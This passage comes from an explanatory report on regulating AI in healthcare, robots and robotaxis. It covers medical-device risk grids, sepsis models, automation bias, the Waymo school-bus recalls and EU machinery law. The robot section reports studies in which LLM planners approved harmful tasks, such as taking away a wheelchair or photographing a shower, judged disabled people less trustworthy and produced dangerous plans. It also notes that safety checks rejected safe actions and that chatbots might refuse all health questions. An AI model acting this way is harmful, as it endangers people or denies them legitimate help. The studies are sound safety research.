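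Scoring each use separately handles this better in principle. The same model could be level I when it translates a notice about office hours and level III when it helps to decide a benefit claim. But this works only if someone notices when the use changes. An official who uses a chatbot for dozens of small tasks a week will not complete a questionnaire for each one, and may not see an important difference between asking it to summarise a claim and asking whether the claim looks genuine.

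## Healthcare

Medical-device regulators were ranking software by its intended use a decade before the EU adopted the AI Act. *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators from around the world, proposed a grid based on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output contributes to a decision about care.

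| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives the next step in care | Output only informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Category IV has the greatest potential impact on patients. A condition is critical if accurate or quick action is vital to avoid death or lasting disability. It is serious if it develops more slowly and is often curable. Output that "drives" care guides the next test or treatment, for example by detecting early signs of a disease. Output that "informs" care does not lead to immediate action.

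Category IV includes a program that reads brain scans to tell whether a stroke was caused by a clot or by bleeding. Doctors use the result to choose a treatment within minutes, and a clot-dissolving drug could kill a patient who is bleeding. A program that warns nurses of possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, would fit category III, because the condition is critical but a clinician still has to examine the patient and decide.

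The third tool calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes. IMDRF puts it in category II, as an aid to treating a serious condition. But the same document says a serious condition should count as critical when lay people use the software without specialist support. A patient who relied on the calculator alone would therefore be using a category III tool.

### A grid without likelihood

The grid has no axis for likelihood. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), a supplement to the grid, says there is no broad consensus on how to estimate the probability that software will fail. It suggests setting that probability to 1 and, if possible, estimating the other factors. An assessor would assume that the sepsis warning fails to appear, then ask how likely the nurses are to miss the illness too and what would happen to the patient.

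This is close to severity-first ranking, and it stops a company from lowering its product's rank by claiming an optimistic failure rate. The drawback is that a good sepsis model and a bad one get the same category. Regulators can use the category to decide how closely to look at a product, but someone still has to measure how well the product works.

The supplement also says that assessors should categorise software before considering safeguards, but the grid already accounts for one safeguard, the doctor's judgement. A program that diagnoses whether a skin lesion is malignant is in category IV, while one that supplies pictures and measurements to help a doctor make the diagnosis is in category III. The lower category is justified only if doctors usually notice when the software is wrong.

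### American device classes

IMDRF's categories have no legal force, and each country has its own classes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has three. Class I covers low-risk products such as bandages, which mostly have to meet general rules, such as those on manufacturing and labelling. Class II covers moderate risks and includes most AI that reads medical images. Makers of Class II devices usually have to show that a new product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Class III covers devices, such as pacemakers, that sustain life or carry high risks, and their makers generally have to provide clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness.

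A comparison with an older product often doesn't require a trial on patients. An AI tool can therefore reach hospitals with good results on stored images but no evidence that patients do better when doctors use it.

Some decision-support software is not legally a medical device. Congress created this exemption in 2016 with four criteria, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decision without replacing it. The professional must also be able to review the reasons for a recommendation. A program that lists the recommended antibiotics for a diagnosed infection and shows the guideline the list is based on could qualify, but one that finds pneumonia on an X-ray could not, because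 it analyses an image.

The FDA revised its interpretation of these criteria on January 6, 2026. Among other changes, it said it would generally not enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without FDA review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the change is not fundamental, because many existing policies remain.

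Both law firms can be right, because the FDA can enforce the law less strictly but cannot rewrite the four criteria. The FDA made the changes without asking for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for a revision of this size. Even a low-risk product can come under FDA oversight because of advertising claims or use in time-critical decisions, according to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*.

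In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to approve a "predetermined change control plan" for updates to an authorised model. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. For example, a company might plan to retrain its stroke program on images from new scanners. If the FDA has approved the plan and the new version passes the agreed tests, the company can release it without another application. The plan doesn't cover changes in the patients, so a hospital still has to watch for distribution shift.

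### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis warning from Epic, a company that sells electronic patient records, without the FDA having reviewed it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues checked its scores against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. At the warning level the researchers studied, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, and 843 of those involved sepsis:

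share of sepsis cases found = 843/2,552 ≈ 33 percent

share of alerts that were right = 843/6,971 ≈ 12 percent.

The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not already given timely antibiotics. When comparing a random patient with sepsis to a random patient without it, the model gave the one with sepsis the higher score 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and the 76 to 83 percent Epic reported.

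Part of the gap probably comes from how developers score such models. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024) tested Epic's model on 77,582 hospital stays at the same university. The model ranked patients correctly 87 percent of the time using predictions from the whole stay, 62 percent using only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53 percent using only those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, which makes it look accurate in old records but of little use to doctors treating patients.

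STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had redesigned its sepsis model. The new version relied less on doctors' antibiotic orders and used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. The 2021 results, and probably Kamran and colleagues' too, describe the original version and shouldn't be counted against the new one. Local training should reduce distribution shift, but it also makes a good result at one hospital weaker evidence for the next, because the two will be using slightly different models.

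Other sepsis tools have done better. In April 2024 the FDA authorised the first AI diagnostic tool for sepsis, the Sepsis ImmunoScore. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied a different warning system, TREWS, at five hospitals. Adjusted for differences between patients, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when they did not. The study was not randomised, and staff may have responded sooner to patients who were easier to help.

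### Recalls and surgical injuries

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, covers recalls among 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of the devices, or 6.3 percent, accounted for 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common reason. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, which suggests that many of the faults could have been found beforehand.

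The recalled devices often had no reported clinical validation. That fits the concern about the class II route, but it doesn't prove that trials would have caught the faults. A recall may also concern something other than the AI, such as a cable. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but had more than 90 percent of the recalls, perhaps because investors pressure them to release products too early, or because they sell more units and so discover more faults.

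The evidence on surgical tools is weaker but more alarming. *As AI Enters the Operating Room* (Reuters, 2026) examined reports to the FDA about TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In the roughly three years before the manufacturer added AI in 2021, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It then received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, including at least ten injuries by November 2025. In one case a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery.

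The reports to the FDA are unverified and often incomplete. The system's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused the injuries. Nobody has published the number of operations before and after the change, so the tenfold rise in injuries can't be converted into a rate per operation. The rise is still a good reason to investigate, because a misplaced instrument near the brain can cause irreversible harm before the surgeon sees any sign of a display error.

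### Clinicians as a safeguard

The usual safeguard against these failures is to have a clinician make the final decision. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested how well this works by asking 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI had produced, but the researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

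| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right after a bad suggestion. That group had only five people, so its figure is rough, but the effect was in the same direction in all three groups.

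*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested how AI advice affects diagnosis by giving 457 clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. Advice from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. Highlighting the parts of the X-ray behind the biased model's answer did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy. The result casts doubt on rules that treat an explanation as a safeguard, although a highlighted image is a crude explanation.

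These figures give a rough break-even point. If a share f of the advice is as bad as the biased model's, the gain and the loss are equal when

2.9 × (1 − f) = 11.3 × f, so f ≈ 0.20.

The advice would then improve average accuracy as long as less than about a fifth of it were that bad. But that average could hide a group of patients who get all the bad advice, such as those over 80.

Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each completed 20 hours of instruction in AI. Doctors who saw error-free advice from a language model scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, while those who saw advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73.3 percent.

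Clinicians who use AI may also become worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to help doctors spot growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4 percent of these examinations before the change and 22.4 percent after. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. If the loss of skill is real, clinicians are a weaker fallback when the software is down.

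Human oversight can work well. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomised more than 100,000 women, AI sorted mammograms by risk, and radiologists read every one, with two radiologists reading the riskiest. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, showed that 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women appeared between screenings, compared with 1.76 under the usual two-reader system. Radiologists also had 44 percent less reading to do. Using AI to direct doctors' attention in this way may be better than asking a doctor to approve every answer it gives.

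Some hospitals could have doctors write down their own diagnosis before they see the software's, or do some of their work without it. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite research suggesting that involving patients in the reasoning can make doctors more critical of AI output, but they note that patients' contribution is mainly psychological rather than knowledge of the right answer. There may be no time for any of these steps when treating sepsis or a stroke, so the software has to be more reliable before anyone uses it.

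### The cost of delay

Sunstein's objection to strict precaution, that delay also carries risks, applies to diagnostic AI. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports a study in *Science* that compared the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36 percent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and physicians scored 47 percent.

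If the second result carried over to real patients, the system would get 330 more diagnoses right in every 1,000 such cases. It may not carry over fully, because simulated patients do not forget symptoms or leave before a scan, and a generalist facing a rare disease would usually consult a specialist. A correct diagnosis also helps only if a treatment exists and the patient gets it in time. Even so, a gap that large suggests slow approval could lead to deaths.

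How long to wait depends on how quickly anyone would notice a fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a diagnostic tool has an 80 percent chance of saving 50 lives a year and a 20 percent chance of a hidden flaw that costs 100 lives a year. A one-year trial would reveal the flaw. Over five years, the expected results are:

| Choice | Calculation | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the trial | 0.8 × 200 | 160 |
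| Release now, and find any flaw within a year | 0.8 × 250 − 0.2 × 100 | 180 |
| Release now, and find no flaw for five years | 0.8 × 250 − 0.2 × 500 | 100 |

Releasing an AI system early is the best option if monitoring is good and the worst if it is poor. A hospital that records only complaints probably has poor monitoring, because a patient with a missed diagnosis may never learn that the software was wrong.

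### The UK commission

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. The commission's 44 recommendations, published a year later, rely heavily on monitoring. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the commission wants new models to be authorised in stages. A hospital would first use a model under close supervision and within tight limits, and the MHRA would grant fuller authorisation once the model had proved safe in practice.

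The size of each stage would matter. If a first stage of 3,000 patients produced no serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1 in 1,000 by the rule of three. In a national service treating a million people a year, that rate would mean serious harm to 1,000 people annually.

The commission also recommends monitoring devices throughout their working lives, letting the public search for safety information on particular devices, and giving the MHRA stronger enforcement powers. *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare* (Robinson, 2026) lists two other proposals. One is version control for devices in use, so that investigators could tell whether an injury involved the old model or the new one. The other is to consider regulating software by function. A product that takes notes and suggests diagnoses could then have different rules for each task.

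A wrong word about an allergy in an AI-written note could reach every later doctor, even though note-taking seems harmless on a grid like IMDRF's. One supplier's note-taking AI will soon be available to more than 70,000 clinicians in the English Midlands. HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, says in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026) that the technology's safety implications are not fully understood, and it has opened an investigation. It also welcomes a recommendation that the MHRA advise manufacturers on human factors, meaning how people actually use a device.

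More than 12,000 people contributed to the evidence of the national commission into AI regulation. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73 percent of the 761 respondents to the commission's call for evidence thought current rules were not sufficient. Those respondents chose to take part, so the figure doesn't represent the public. In separate workshops, 78 members of the public put accuracy first and considered human oversight a critical condition.

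The government accepted all 44 recommendations on October 6, 2026, but acceptance alone did not change the law. Robinson reports that the MHRA was due to publish draft guidance on changing devices by December 2026 and a full plan by spring 2027. Staged release also needs people in hospitals who can spot a problem and stop the software. Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation, the commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the health service has the capacity and skills to do this at scale.

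### Chatbots as medical advisers

Medical device rules depend mostly on what the maker says a product is for. The Washington Times (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both say people should not use their chatbots to diagnose illness. Yet OpenAI says 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to Digital Health Insights.

A chatbot that tells someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital belongs in category III or IV of IMDRF's grid if judged by its actual use, but may fall outside the grid if judged by its stated purpose. The Medical Republic's *Who's accountable when your AI health assistant gets it wrong?* reports that AI companies present their assistants as wellness tools, while their terms of use limit liability to $100 at OpenAI and Anthropic and $500 at Google. The US FDA largely leaves low-risk wellness products alone, a policy it kept in January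 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*.

The decision-support exemption protects these companies less, because it covers only software for health professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that its device policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers, so the FDA could decide that a particular health chatbot is a device. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, is harder to describe as a source of general information because it can analyse a user's medical records and data from wearables.

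Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health soon after its launch and reported in *Nature Medicine* that it underestimated the urgency of 52 percent of emergencies. It did better on textbook emergencies such as strokes than on cases where the danger was less obvious. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios* describes a test in which nine language models accepted false medical information in 32 percent of the original prompts. Several failed to object to a discharge note that told patients with a bleeding oesophagus to drink cold milk. Newer models may do better on both tests.

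Medical chatbots can fail patients even when the underlying model performs well on its own, so a better model would not necessarily solve the problem. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. On their own, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent, no better than people who used their usual methods, such as a search engine. Users left out important details or did not pick the right answer from several suggestions. The models were old by late 2026, but testing a newer one on complete case descriptions would still miss this kind of failure.

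ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, ranked the misuse of chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026, according to *AI Chatbot Use in Healthcare Raises Safety and Trust Concerns*. The ranking doesn't measure the benefit to people whom a chatbot persuades to see a doctor in time, or to those who have no doctor to ask.

Regulating chatbots by function, as the UK commission suggests for medical software, might work better than exempting them or treating them entirely as medical devices. A regulator could set safety tests for answers about symptoms, using real people who describe their problems badly, without regulating the chatbot's help with essays. The company might respond by making the chatbot refuse all health questions. To discourage that, the regulator could start with a narrow requirement, such as recognising emergencies and sending people to hospital.

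## Robots and automated vehicles

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electronic faults, starts much like the grid for medical software, which leaves out the probability that the software will fail. Engineers assume that a part has malfunctioned, rate how dangerous that would be, and use the rating to decide how hard they must work to prevent it. The method suits brakes and airbags, but is harder to apply to a model that learned to recognise pedestrians from examples, and harder still to a household robot that takes orders in ordinary language.

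### Integrity levels for cars

ISO 26262 rates each hazard by severity, exposure and controllability, according to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*. Severity ranges from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries), and exposure from E0 (incredibly unlikely) to E4 (high probability). Controllability ranges from C0 to C3 (difficult or impossible for the driver to control).

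The three ratings together determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (least strict) to D (strictest). The standard provides a lookup table for this, which Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* reproduces. Adding the three numbers gives the same result as the table if none of them is zero.

| S + E + C | Level |
|---|---|
| 6 or less | None (ordinary quality management) |
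| 7 | A |
| 8 | B |
| 9 | C |
| 10 | D |

Suppose a car's software fails to brake as the car approaches stopped traffic at 80 kilometres an hour. The crash could kill someone (severity S3), and cars meet stopped traffic on almost every trip (exposure E4). If the car has a driver with a working brake pedal, and tests show that 95 percent of drivers would brake in time, controllability is C2. The total is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9, which gives level C. In a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel, controllability is C3, and the same failure gets level D.

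Adding the ratings is easier to defend than FMEA's method of multiplying them, because the steps are roughly tenfold. The standard's annex suggests C1 if at least 99 percent of drivers can avoid harm, C2 if at least 90 percent can, and C3 if fewer can. But the definitions also rely on words such as "usually" and "unlikely", and Synopsys' *What is ASIL* asks whether exposure to black ice should be rated the same in Tahiti as in Canada. SAE's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023) gives worked results, but only for collisions involving systems that control the car's motion. The scheme is open to risk hacking, because the manufacturer in the braking example could lower the level from C to B by raising its estimate of how many drivers can avoid harm from 95 to 99 percent.

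One component can have several levels. In a dissertation on fully electromechanical brakes, Schrade concludes that the system must guarantee gentle braking at level D, presumably because drivers need it on every trip and have no other good way to slow down.

For random hardware faults, level D sets a target of less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Software has no such target, but its level determines how strictly engineers must specify, review and test it.

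### Protective functions on industrial robots

Factories use a similar method to rate protective functions, such as a laser scanner that stops a robot arm when someone comes too close. Under ISO 13849, a standard for machine safety controls, engineers set a required performance level from a to e based on whether an injury could be serious, whether people are often exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. If the arm could crush someone who has little chance of escaping, the scanner needs level d when people rarely enter the area and level e when they often do.

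Level d allows a safety function to fail dangerously, on average, once every one million to ten million hours. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, made this level the default for a robot's safety functions and required that no single fault could disable them. The 2025 revision gives more detailed requirements for individual functions.

In a factory with 100 robots that each run 6,000 hours a year, scanners at level d would together have at most 0.6 dangerous failures a year. Most of those would hurt nobody, because a failure can cause injury only if someone is in the arm's path while the scanner is not working.

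The scanner doesn't need information about what the robot is doing or why. A factory can therefore use a learned program to plan the arm's movements, as long as conventional electronics can always stop the arm. This arrangement works only if the danger comes from the robot's movement and stopping it makes people safe.

### Where learned behaviour doesn't fit

Both schemes depend on engineers being able to state what correct behaviour is. Under ISO 26262, developers write requirements for software and test it against them. But nobody can write a complete requirement for "recognise pedestrians", because nobody can list every way a pedestrian might look to a camera. Developers use training examples in place of the missing detail. A network that fails to detect someone in a costume may be running exactly as its developers built it, in which case the error is not a malfunction under ISO 26262.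 ISO 21448, with its four areas of known and unknown scenarios, covers such failures.

Robots also have trouble in open surroundings. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) contrasts controlled factories with homes, where people move unpredictably and a small perception error can injure someone. A scanner that stopped a household robot whenever a person came near would keep it from helping anyone out of a chair. The scanner also wouldn't prevent a fire if the robot put a metal spoon in the microwave.

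An analyst can examine every movement of a welding robot, but a household robot that takes instructions in ordinary language could be given an endless range of tasks. Whether an instruction is safe can also depend on the kitchen where the robot carries it out.

In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in cars. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI component, specify what its training and test data must cover, argue from evidence that the remaining errors are acceptable, and keep checking the system after release. It does not set a general failure rate that a neural network must meet. ISO can issue a "publicly available specification" like this one faster than a full standard, but must review it within three years, so a decision on its future is due by the end of 2027.

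Stopping a humanoid robot can be dangerous. When an arm bolted to the floor loses power, its brakes hold it in place, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on the person the shutdown was meant to protect. In 2025 ISO was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. It covers workplaces, so it would not set requirements for humanoids in homes.

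### Robots directed by language models

Many experimental robots use a language model to turn a request into a series of actions. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024; *International Journal of Social Robotics*, 2025), Azeem, Hundt and colleagues tested whether such models would refuse harmful requests. They gave four chatbots a description of a robot with arms and a camera, then asked them to rate 31 harmful tasks, along with ordinary ones such as making coffee.

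| Chatbot (December 2023) | Harmful tasks rated acceptable | Harmful tasks rated feasible |
|---|---|---|
| HuggingChat (Llama 2) | 10 | 13 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8 | 17 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 |
| Copilot (GPT-4) | 1 | 4 |

All four models accepted a task that involved taking a mobility aid, such as a wheelchair, away from its user without permission. All four rejected a request that used the term "sexual predation", but ChatGPT and HuggingChat accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. These models seem to have responded more to alarming words than to what the robot would do.

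The first column of results is the stronger evidence. The researchers count "feasible" as approval, but a model could correctly call stealing a credit card feasible and still refuse to do it. They ran each test once, on models that are now old, without any robot moving. They consider a system unsafe if it fails once, but they don't take passing as proof that it is safe. They are plainly right about passing, given the size of the test. Even if the tasks were a random sample of harmful requests, 31 correct refusals would leave a failure rate of nearly 10 percent possible by the rule of three.

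The study also found discrimination. GPT-3.5, for example, rated blind and paralysed people as less trustworthy partners for a shared task. A care-home robot that acted on such ratings would treat its main users worst.

A robot can cause harm while following a harmless instruction. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot told to put down a knife while a child is nearby. The robot could follow the instruction by leaving the knife on the table or by putting it in a drawer, but only the drawer keeps it out of the child's reach. The paper's benchmark, DESPITE, has 12,279 tasks of this kind, and a program checks each plan against fixed rules. On the 1,044 hardest tasks, Gemini 3 Pro failed to produce a workable plan only 0.4 percent of the time, but more than 28 percent of its plans were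 dangerous. GPT-5 did best, but nearly one in five of its workable plans was still dangerous.

Among 18 open models, larger ones planned much better but were only slightly better at avoiding danger. Zhang and colleagues found that the results closely fit a simple formula:

share of tasks done safely ≈ share planned successfully × share in which the model avoids danger.

Better planning can increase the number of dangerous plans that a robot could carry out. The smallest Llama model produced workable plans for 0.5 percent of tasks and avoided danger in 41.4 percent, while the largest produced workable plans for 52.5 percent and avoided danger in 52.0 percent. Multiplying the share of tasks with workable plans by the share where the model did not avoid danger gives the rate of workable but dangerous plans, which was about 0.3 percent for the smallest model and 25 percent for the largest. The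 smallest model was mostly harmless because it rarely produced a workable plan.

Recognising a danger is also easier than avoiding it throughout a long task. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) first tested whether nine models could judge the safety of single actions, such as wiping a stove burner that might be hot. Gemini 3 Pro caught 99.2 percent of the unsafe actions but rejected 22.7 percent of the safe ones. The models then had to plan whole household tasks, such as boiling a potato, in rooms with an average of 12 hazards. Gemini 3 Pro completed 78.19 percent of the tasks safely, and every other model scored below 65 percent.

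Part of the drop may be simple arithmetic. A model that independently avoided each of 12 hazards 98 percent of the time would avoid them all in only

0.98¹² ≈ 78 percent

of tasks.

Neither DESPITE nor CAPSafe gives an injury rate. DESPITE counts a robot that interrupts a church service as dangerous, and CAPSafe counts an open cupboard as a hazard. But both benchmarks described the surroundings to the models in text, whereas a real robot also has to see a knife and grip it. In *OopsieVerse* (2026), which simulates damage from a robot's movements, NVIDIA's GR00T model consistently completed more household tasks than it completed safely.

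A second model could watch for collisions, but current ones don't seem ready. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, 2026) tested three models on simulated clips of robots near people and objects. The best model scored 56 percent, compared with 74 percent for a human expert.

Newer models will probably score higher on all these tests, but moderate progress would not make a language model fit to serve as the protective function, because one failure in five tasks is very far from one in a million hours. Until models are reliable enough, designers can restrict what they control, for example by limiting the arm's force and keeping knives in a drawer the robot can't open. Hundt and colleagues also want independent certification like that for aircraft or medicines, according to King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models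 risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025). Certification would need a stated domain, because no test could cover everything a person might ask a robot to do.

### Robotaxis compared with human drivers

Robotaxis have a much better record than these robots, though in a narrower job. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had over the same 271 million miles, as well as the 95 percent reduction in the most serious crashes. The reduction varies by crash type.

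| Crashes with injuries | Expected of human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at intersections | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrians | 93 | 7 |
| Cyclists | 65 | 9 |

Rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. The count includes crashes regardless of fault, so it doesn't show how many happened because a human driver ran into a Waymo, or how many of those followed unnecessary braking by the Waymo.

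Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports that the law requires and lets others download the data. To estimate the human rate, it leaves out freeways, adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and allows for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without that last adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be about 74 percent lower.

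### School buses

Good average performance can hide a particular kind of situation in which a system does badly. American drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In 2025 a Waymo in Georgia stopped for such a bus, then drove around it, passing close to children who were getting off. The US car-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation that October.

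In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars would stop for a school bus, then drive on before it turned off its lights or withdrew its stop arm. The report also mentions that Waymo designed the software to avoid delaying buses. If that feature contributed, the fault was partly in the specification, because a rule meant to help buses in traffic is dangerous when children are getting off.

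Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that authorities in Texas asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but the company declined and said its recent fixes were sufficient. Its cars continued to pass school buses illegally. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, describes one case in Austin on January 12, 2026. The car stopped and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding.

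The robotaxi did no worse than the five human drivers who passed the same bus during that stop, but a flaw in Waymo's software or remote assistance can recur across a whole fleet and endanger children at many stops. The car could have had a second check, such as a rule against moving while its cameras detect an extended stop arm, whatever a remote assistant answers.

On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the defect. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said every car had the new software, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Schools in Austin have recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête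 sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). That is encouraging, but schools were closed for much of the summer, and the lack of citations is weak evidence without knowing how many stopped buses the cars encountered.

Crash statistics can't settle the matter because they leave out cars that pass a stopped bus without hitting anyone. Distance isn't a useful unit either. Waymo had driven 21 million driverless miles in Austin by June, so 19 violations come to about one per 1.1 million miles, which sounds rare. The relevant measure is the number of violations per stopped bus, compared with the same rate for human drivers.

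Children near schools are at risk even when no bus is involved. In January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car during the morning drop-off. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened another investigation. A human driver might have hit the child too, but a cautious one might have slowed down after seeing a crossing guard and double-parked cars.

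If robotaxis were suspended around schools, people would make many of the same trips with human drivers, who have more injury crashes. In Austin, human drivers have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo has 0.52, so the city should expect about 2.7 more injury crashes for every million miles that a suspension moved to human drivers. Ranking harms by severity first could still favour some restriction, because the harm to avoid is the death of a child. It would probably be better to narrow the cars' operating domain so that they avoid streets with bus stops at the times when the buses run. This would move far fewer trips to human drivers than a suspension would, and it would work even if the software fix did not.

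### AI in machinery under EU law

The EU had to decide which law should govern robots. An industrial robot with an AI system that detects people would have come under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council took machinery out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by August 2, 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as data, human oversight, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents.

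The case for the change is that it avoids duplicate checks. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, explains that a manufacturer should no longer have to assess the AI component under one law and then the complete machine under another. A single assessment could also be safer, because whether a person detector is good enough depends on how fast the robot arm moves and how quickly it can stop.

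The European Trade Union Confederation objects that workers lose protection in the meantime. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake for people. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system doesn't react, and only the driver's braking prevents an accident. No record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. Ståhl and Romani argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate checks, and that nobody yet knows how completely its safeguards will carry over.

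Manufacturers can use the AI Act's technical standards until standards for the new requirements exist. Ståhl and Romani correctly object that a standard can set out how to meet a legal duty but cannot create one. Most of the Act's standards are also late.

The gap is smaller than it appears, however, because the AI Act's high-risk rules for other products don't start until August 2028 either. Even if machinery had stayed in the main regime, the Act would have placed no binding requirements on the forklift's braking system before then. The Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements will also apply from January 2027. The regulation requires an outside check of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, though manufacturers may dispute whether that covers a model that stops learning before sale.

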